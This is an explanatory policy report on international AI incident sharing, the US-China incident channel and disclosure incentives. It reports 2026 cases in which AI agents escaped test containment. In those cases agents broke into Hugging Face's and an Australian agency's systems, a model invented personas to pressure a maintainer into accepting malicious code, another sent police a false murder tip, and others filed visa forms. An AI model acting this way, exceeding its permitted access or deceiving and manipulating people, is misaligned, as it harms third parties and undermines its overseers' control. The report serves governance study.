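# International cooperation on AI incident sharing and oversight of frontier training

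## Why governments share or withhold warnings about AI

Governments cooperate on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence in two main ways. One is incident sharing, in which a government, or a company on its territory, tells another government or an international body that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The other is oversight of training, in which an outside body gets the power to hear about, inspect, limit or stop a company's training of its most capable models. Incident sharing between states is patchy, and joint oversight of training by rival powers exists only as proposals.

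At a summit in Washington in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, negotiators had in mind warnings that someone had detected a rogue AI operating somewhere in the world, and warnings that an autonomous system had just done something the other side might mistake for an attack. American AI companies had also been calling for slower development, and the hotline might in time have supported a common pace. China was less receptive to a common pace than to sharing warnings, because it suspected that a common pace would hold Chinese AI back.

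Governments are more suspicious of oversight of training than of sharing warnings, because oversight constrains how they develop AI. A warning covers one event, and the government that sends it decides what to disclose and can stop sending warnings if the arrangement goes badly. A state that accepts oversight gives up some freedom to build what it thinks it needs, possibly before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. It also has to believe that its rival is keeping to the same limit. This requires inspections, which let inspectors see secrets, a trade-off familiar to arms control negotiators. A hidden training run is also a greater risk to states that comply than a hidden incident, because they may permanently lose a lead rather than miss a warning.

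Even warnings, which are easier to give, are scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. Six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Sixteen had them for setting standards. The assessment used public information, so it would miss a private channel between two intelligence services, but countries probably do write rules sooner than they tell each other about failures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks better information and incident sharing second in importance among its proposals, on the ground that companies and governments now mostly learn their lessons alone.

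### Terms

*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. It counts four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. For example, a state-sponsored hacking group with Chinese links used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used this case and nine others to test rules for deciding when an incident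 calls for an international response.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. (The OECD's closest term, "AI hazard", is broader and covers any event in which an AI system is potentially harmful.) One of the ten test cases is almost a pure near miss. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the digital keys that let one program log in to another. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-step scale, and the harm a criminal could have done with the same access at 4 to 5. As this case shows, the line between a near miss and a harmful event is blurry in practice. The distinction matters because laws tend to attach duties to harm, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that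 requires near-miss reporting.

Frontier training is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, including the further training that follows the first large run. For example, it includes both OpenAI's initial training of a new flagship model on an enormous body of text and its later training of that model to follow instructions and use tools. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. A compute threshold is a cutoff based on that total. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

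The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what a system can do rather than by a fixed amount of computing, because the state of the art keeps advancing. A computing threshold is attractive because a company can work out whether a training run will cross it before the run starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The definition therefore partly determines how early an overseer could step in.

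Governments record their promises to each other in three kinds of document. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, such as the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A political agreement is a commitment that governments do not intend to be legally binding, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023. A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement, usually between agencies and usually not binding, that sets out how they will work together. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024 so that their AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could run tests jointly. Lawyers classify a document by whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not by its title. How much a document's legal form affects what states later do is disputed.

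### What a warning brings in, and what it costs

A government that reports an AI incident can hope for help from other governments. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) might escape its developer's control and run on rented servers in three other countries. The developer's government has no power to switch those servers off, but the governments of those countries do, if they know about them. A government also has reason to share warnings because if it never sends any, it will probably stop receiving them. Reporting also builds trust, which can matter a great deal within an hour or so. If a malfunctioning American system starts probing Chinese power stations, Washington will want to tell Beijing that it is a malfunction, and be believed, before Beijing decides how to respond.

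Sharing warnings also helps governments and companies fix problems over the longer term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a system for reporting harmful events narrows the gap between what industry and government know, and lets them coordinate on fixes. The argument is about one state's companies and regulators, but it also applies across countries, because developers often run into failures that another developer has already had.

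A government also weighs what it could lose by sharing a warning. Other states and its own voters may blame it for the incident. Foreign customers may drop its companies' products, or foreign regulators may ban them. A useful description of what went wrong can expose secrets, such as how a model works, what the military uses it for, or how the security services found out. It can also show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, at least until every developer with the same weakness has fixed it.

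### A rule for when to report

A simple piece of arithmetic puts these considerations together. Let s be the value of the help and reciprocity that reporting brings, c the cost of disclosure, p the chance that others discover an incident that the government has concealed, and d the penalty it pays if they do. A government that reports ends up with s − c. A government that conceals can expect to lose p × d. Reporting is the better choice when s − c is greater than −(p × d), which rearranges to:

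s + p × d > c

If s = 2, d = 10 and c = 5, the break-even chance of discovery is (c − s) ÷ d, or 0.3. If the government thinks it has a 20% chance of being found out, the left-hand side is 4, which is less than 5, so it keeps quiet. At 40%, the left-hand side is 6, so it reports. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities and the unit is arbitrary. The rule can show whether a change in the arrangements favours reporting or keeping quiet.

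| Change | s | d | c | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Confidential channel | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Confidential channel, less help | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Reward for reporting | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Double penalty for concealment | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Extra punishment of 5 for any incident, reported or not | 2 | 15 | 10 | 0.53 |

Confidentiality lowers c, because a government that can tell only a few trusted officials abroad risks less embarrassment and fewer lost sales. In the table, it then reports even when discovery is unlikely. But fewer recipients may also mean less help, so part of the gain is offset in the third row.

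A group of states could reward reporting by promising technical help to any member that reports, or by passing its own warnings only to members that do. If a government gains more from reporting an incident than it loses, it has reason to report even when it is certain that nobody would otherwise find out.

Independent detection raises p without changing the break-even point. The chance of such detection probably varies a lot between AI incidents. An agent that breaks into other people's computers leaves traces on machines its developer does not own, so the victims may well discover it. When a model deceives its testers inside a company's laboratory, there is no trace outside the building, so p may be close to zero, in which case, with the starting numbers, no government would report the incident.

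Harsher punishment brings more honesty when it targets concealment. The import ban in the last row instead falls on any country that has a serious incident, whether or not the country disclosed it. This raises c along with d, and the break-even point rises from 0.3 to more than 0.5. States that want warnings have to treat countries that disclose an incident visibly better than countries whose incidents are discovered.

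The rule leaves out everybody else. Only what comes back to the reporting government appears in s. Suppose a warning would be worth 20 to other countries together and the chance of discovery is 20%. The government loses 3 by reporting and expects to lose 2 by concealing, so it conceals, and saves itself 1 at a cost of 20 to its neighbours. (It also has to know that an incident has happened, which the rule takes for granted and which, for AI, is often false.)

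### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a "disclosure dilemma" in which a state has information that would help enforce an international rule and wants to use it, but fears what will happen if the information spreads. The decision is difficult only when two conditions hold. The state must stand to gain from showing who broke the rule and who did not, which the book calls "incrimination benefits". Wide circulation must also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the state that disclosed the information, which the book calls "adaptation costs".

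In one of Carnegie and Carson's examples, from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that pointed to mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the release what Germany could see, went back, and destroyed the graves. Firms face a similar problem. A 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter describes a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies in which South Korea refused to hand over its shipyards' input costs, saying that competitors would profit from them. The European Union could not tell whether that was the real reason or an excuse.

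The draft chapter gives two reasons against publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details behind it. The details are often what makes the information usable, as when a court needs the intercepted order itself rather than a summary. And a state that accuses its rival without showing evidence looks like it is making things up. Telling only close allies avoids both problems but reaches too few governments to win a vote or organise a penalty.

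Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that can keep secrets. It would receive the raw material in confidence, have its own experts check it, and publish only their conclusions. Informed states would then have an option besides silence and full publicity. After the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted similar procedures, the United States supplied intelligence that helped to indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) used new data on intelligence that states had passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and found that stronger protection for secrets led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie and Carson write in a draft chapter that the end of the Cold War opened the way for the agency's reforms, so warmer relations between states may explain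 some of the improvement.

A body that keeps secrets lowers c in the reporting rule. How much this would help with AI depends on what is being shared. The theory fits oversight of training rather well. If two powers had agreed to limit training runs and one's spies discovered a hidden data centre in the other's territory, the first would face the dilemma the theory describes, because it would want to expose the breach without revealing its spies.

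Confidential channels suit incident sharing much less well, because a government's most useful warnings concern failures at home. Carnegie and Carson say that a state with evidence against itself or its friends faces no dilemma, because it has nothing to gain from disclosure and so withholds the evidence. Confidentiality doesn't give such a state a reason to share, so the incentive has to come from the prospect of useful help or a real chance of discovery.

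Fear of leaks can also discourage sharing. Research has found that secrecy at international organisations is stronger than most people would guess, and that it does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation said that members expect a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems, but keep using them because everyone else stays out. That is enough protection against a middling power or a rival shipbuilder. But the few states that can get in are the ones an American AI developer would most want to keep from learning about a weakness in its systems.

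Confidentiality creates political problems even where it works. States decide case by case what to hand over, so a powerful state can steer an organisation into scrutinising its rivals rather than its friends. Outsiders also cannot check conclusions that rest on evidence they are not allowed to see.

### Companies know first

With AI, unlike in earlier cases, the government usually isn't the one holding the secret. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that private companies hold much of the crucial data about AI systems and guard it closely for commercial reasons. Gomez and colleagues call the result "detection asymmetry": for most types of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it causes harm, and the developer has the least reason to report it. The developer's view is also incomplete.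 If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company may notice the theft but cannot see what the thieves do next, and police who later investigate an attack may not know that a stolen model was involved.

Companies can also be slow to find out what their own systems have done, and a government hotline can't carry a warning about an incident until someone discovers it. In September 2026, according to the Asharq Al-Awsat article *واشنطن وبكين تستحدثان «قناة اتصال» خاصّة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents it used in research had mistakenly uploaded 53 images from its users to outside hosting sites, though it said the links were not public. Most of the transfers had happened before the company tightened security in August. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and expected this to take months. Its chief executive, Sam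 Altman, conceded that the reviews and disclosures had gone more slowly than the company would have liked.

A warning therefore reaches other countries only if the company decides to share it and then the government does too. The same rule applies to both decisions, with different numbers. In an invented example, if companies tell their governments about six in ten incidents and governments pass on half of those, other countries learn of three in ten. Firms quickly stop sharing when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing business to competitors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is the industry's own body, and its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in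 models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities.

People who study the problem disagree about how to handle the first of the two decisions. Gomez and colleagues argue that detection asymmetry makes compulsory reporting necessary, because the party with the data will not volunteer it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts formal reporting for clearly defined serious incidents but would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It cautions that companies will share less through such a channel if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in this position, since they would bear the burden of a broader duty, but the mechanism is plausible. The last row of the table describes the same mechanism for states. A government can change a company's incentives by law, fining it for hiding an incident and shielding it from penalties for admitting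 one, while an international body mostly lacks that power over states.

Sometimes the companies don't detect an incident either. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point to state-run influence campaigns, some of which produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them. A government that learns of an AI incident from its spies is again in the position Carnegie and Carson describe, where it has a rival to accuse but must protect its source.

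## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents being tested had broken into, or interfered with, other people's computer systems. Four cases, one of them in two parts, are documented well enough to date most of the steps from the event to the public announcement. The records of these cases contain no warning from one government to another.

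| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July | None known | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian health data portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 23 September |
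| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 28 July (the tester was a government body) | By 6 August |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police, 7 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic models' US visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, or May to August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | State Department, 8 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October |

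### Who told whom

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's security alarm went off only on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and by then the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned on 20 July that the intruder was its own. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

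Almost two months earlier, in late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should have had no access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that agents were also leaving each other messages, or why it mattered. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI later conceded early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had failed to share the information internally before the question of telling a government came up.

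In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) mentioned notices to Hugging Face, to the maker of the flawed software that let the agents out, and to the owners of other accounts the agents had used, but none to a government. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, suggested that Congress ask OpenAI whether it had internal rules on when to tell law enforcement or government, and whether it had followed them.

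The Australian case went much more slowly. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Australia four weeks after its security team had written up the breach. Halfway through those four weeks, on 26 August, it published its full report on Hugging Face.

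It then sent an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September and that the agency's staff first looked at it the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

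Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports an 84-day gap between the breach and the email. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* quotes Albanese's complaint that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all", so presumably the US government had not warned Australia either.

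The British government found out almost at once because it was running the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test machine, and its staff stopped every run within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

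AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident, worked with it to warn the users whom the agent had contacted, and published an account within nine days. In it, AISI acknowledged that it had left internet access on, misworded some of the tasks and built no monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Disclosure was an easier decision for AISI than it would be for a company, because AISI held all the logs, had no customers to lose, and has the job of finding out and publishing what models do. The account does not mention notifying the US government, although GitHub and both models are American.

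Anthropic found its cases in a review of old test records that it began in July and later widened to less serious behaviour. In one, a Claude model working through randomly selected websites sent Philadelphia police an invented witness report about an unsolved murder. The police site's spam filter discarded it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

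Anthropic's models had also filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none. Accounts of the dates conflict. A department official put 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If the official is right, most of the forms went unexplained for more than a year.

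### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before the companies knew anything had happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Australian breach and 30 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and 9 to report it. OpenAI took 8 days to find the Hugging Face incident and 1 to report it. Only OpenAI's 30-day reporting delay in August and September looks like one that a reporting deadline would have shortened by much.

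Victims did not reliably detect the incidents themselves. Hugging Face spotted its intruder within days, but Services Australia missed its own for 12 weeks. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the false tip, but nobody at the police department knew that an AI model had written it. Hugging Face published its announcement four days before OpenAI worked out whose agent was involved. This makes it easier for a company or government to stay quiet about an incident, since the victim may not notice it or may not know who was responsible.

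### What American rules required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. On speed alone, OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met both deadlines, Anthropic's notice to the police would have met California's but not New York's, and OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed both.

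But California's law probably did not cover most of these events, because it defines an incident narrowly. An event counts if stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury. It also counts if harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt in any of the four cases. Three were near misses: a spam filter stopped the police tip, missing fields stopped the visa forms, and a careful maintainer stopped the attack on the software project. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to meeting the definition because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived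 anyone. California keeps these reports confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

A report under either law goes to a state office. California may share the reports it receives with the federal government, but the law does not require the developer to notify the victim or anyone abroad.

The federal government had no comparable law and relied on companies' promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign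 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

In the passages that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, the companies promise to identify and fix problems promptly, but they do not commit to telling the victim or any government about them. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signers did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The accord may well help companies find out sooner what their agents have done, which is where most of the delay occurred, but it does nothing to get that information to anyone outside the company.

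By contrast, the federal government already had a channel for ordinary software flaws. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle to send federal agencies and private companies information about vulnerabilities and how to fix them. Gold Eagle is meant to handle flaws like the one OpenAI's agents exploited to get online, but not reports that agents had found such a flaw and used it to escape.

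### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Five days later Anthropic told it about the visa forms and other cases. The Force responded by publicly demanding that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. It would not tolerate late reports, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* by the Polish radio station RMF24. The Force named no penalties and, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, did not explain how compliance would be checked.

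Even so, the demand is broader than either state law in one respect, because it covers cases in which nobody was hurt. It also came from officials with influence over companies that want government contracts and light regulation, so the companies have reason to take it seriously. But it doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or offer any protection to companies that admit to one. A company deciding whether to report a borderline case would get little guidance from it.

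The Force has since made more progress on controls inside companies than on reporting. On 17 October, Clayton called working out how companies report incidents a central priority and said the Force was considering a mandatory rule, according to MeriTalk. The Force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group and organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the new task force will probably concentrate on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and that its practical effect is not yet known.

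On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's signers and agreed on deadlines. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these milestones but none for reporting incidents.

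### Warnings between companies

The large developers can share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025. Each member decides what to pass on, and very little is public about how often members have used the agreement.

Anthropic seems to have learned of the danger from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, not through the Forum's information-sharing agreement. It began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and got into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. A private warning in late May, when a team at OpenAI first saw agents getting online, might have led Anthropic to start looking two months sooner. Forum members may have exchanged messages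 that nobody has mentioned publicly. But even frequent messages between members would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia, since neither belongs to the Forum and the agreement does not oblige members to warn anyone else.

### The scientists' letter

In October about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body on AI and a registry of incidents. Critics replied that the events of the summer were engineering failures.

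The critics have a good deal of evidence on their side. AISI left its agents free to roam the internet and, in some runs, gave them instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. OpenAI's agents escaped through a server that the company had connected to the internet so that they could install software. Better network controls and closer monitoring would have prevented much of this, and all three organisations have promised them. (AISI adds that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so bad test design is not the whole explanation.)

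The reply is a weak argument against a registry, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all running powerful models with inadequate containment in the same few months, and Anthropic found its own cases because OpenAI had published. The reply is a stronger argument against a new international body, because the repair in each case was local and did not need another government's help.

A registry would also work only if someone reported incidents to it. In late August, Australia did not yet know about the breach that OpenAI had found there. The US government could have warned Australia only if it knew, and no federal rule required OpenAI to report the breach. The same gap would limit the warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, because a government may not learn of incidents that its companies don't have to report. In the Australian case, a duty to report would have saved at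 most the 30 days after OpenAI found the breach, and only if US officials had then decided to tell Australia.

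## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The American and Chinese governments each gave the new channel for AI incidents one sentence in their written accounts of the September summit. Neither sentence defines an incident or names an agency that would receive reports.

### How the channel came about

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that three weeks before the visit, a White House memo accused China of stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

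By July, officials were planning talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The next day he told CNBC that they had agreed on an "incident line". He said the protocols would come later so that both sides could first agree on the main dangers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that his examples of these dangers were uncontrollable agents and hackers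 who work for no state.

The summit nearly ended with nothing about AI in writing. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Khaleej Times reported. On the afternoon of 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the meeting as having ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House posted a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November.

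### The Chinese account

Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) matches the fact sheet on the main points: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for incidents. But it uses "AI" throughout and leaves out the agreement to use the term "super intelligence", which the White House listed as an outcome. It adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible.

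Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke in his briefing of making good use of dialogue and jointly preventing misuse of AI, and said that the two countries should not "guard against each other". He did not mention the incident channel. Beijing may care more about the dialogue, where it can object to American restrictions, while Bessent cares more about the alerts. Washington is wary of the dialogue growing. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

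The US and China issued separate statements, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. The channel therefore rests on a loose political agreement, because there is no published joint text to which either side can hold the other.

### Which incidents would count

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would give. Within seven weeks, Bessent had added that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but nobody has mentioned a more specific deadline than "prompt". Public statements at that point still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'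 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. To show how much the choice matters, the table applies both thresholds, and the one in Bessent's proposal, to this year's incidents as if the victims had been Chinese.

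| Incident, with a Chinese victim | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Threat to national security (Bessent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into a model-hosting company | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| OpenAI agent gets into a government health data portal | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Anthropic model pressures a software maintainer to accept malicious code | No | No | Probably not |
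| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | No | No | No |

Under Chan's threshold, the United States would probably have had nothing to send all year. That might suit both governments, because a channel used only for grave incidents would rarely embarrass either of them. But their officials would then exchange their first message during an emergency.

Triolo suggested staffing the channel with dedicated technical experts based in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argued that an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The two suggestions are compatible if technical staff handle most messages and can quickly pass urgent ones to the leaders. So far, the best-known American contact is the Treasury secretary, whose department does not test AI models.

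### What each government can find out

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither government now gets the information from its companies that a channel would require. They say the United States lacks a federal reporting duty and has weak testing capacity. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

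China has more law on incident reporting. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, imposes a broader duty through its rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. An ordinary company must report a sufficiently serious incident to the CAC's provincial office within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure must tell its sector's regulator and the police within one hour. An incident is serious enough if, for example, it leaks more than a million people's personal data or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Flaws in software products must be reported to the industry ministry within two days.

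These deadlines are much shorter than the ones in California and New York. But the authorities wrote the rules for hacked networks and illegal content, not for runaway agents. The four-hour duty seems to fall on the company whose network suffers the incident, so a developer whose agent breaks into another company's network may not have to report it under that rule. An escape that does little damage falls below the threshold, as most of the American incidents fell below California's.

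Lee and Hedlin see China's main weakness as a split between authority and expertise. The CAC has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But it shares oversight with the industry and science ministries, the economic planning agency and other bodies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced model or its internal logs. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of their strongest models. Many of those models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer sees much less of how people use them after release.

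Triolo also thinks that both countries need compulsory reporting at home before they can agree on when to notify each other. This seems right for incidents inside a laboratory but is too strong for incidents with a victim, because the victim's government can also use a warning channel to ask questions. If a Chinese company had caught an intruder, Beijing could ask Washington whose agent it was, even without a reporting law.

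The answer might still be slow. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked about the break-in on the day the company announced it, an honest American official could only have said "we don't know" until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own four days later, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that. The channel would be much more useful to a government that could compel its companies to search their logs within hours, even if it required no routine reports from them.

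### Shenzhen and an unwritten rule

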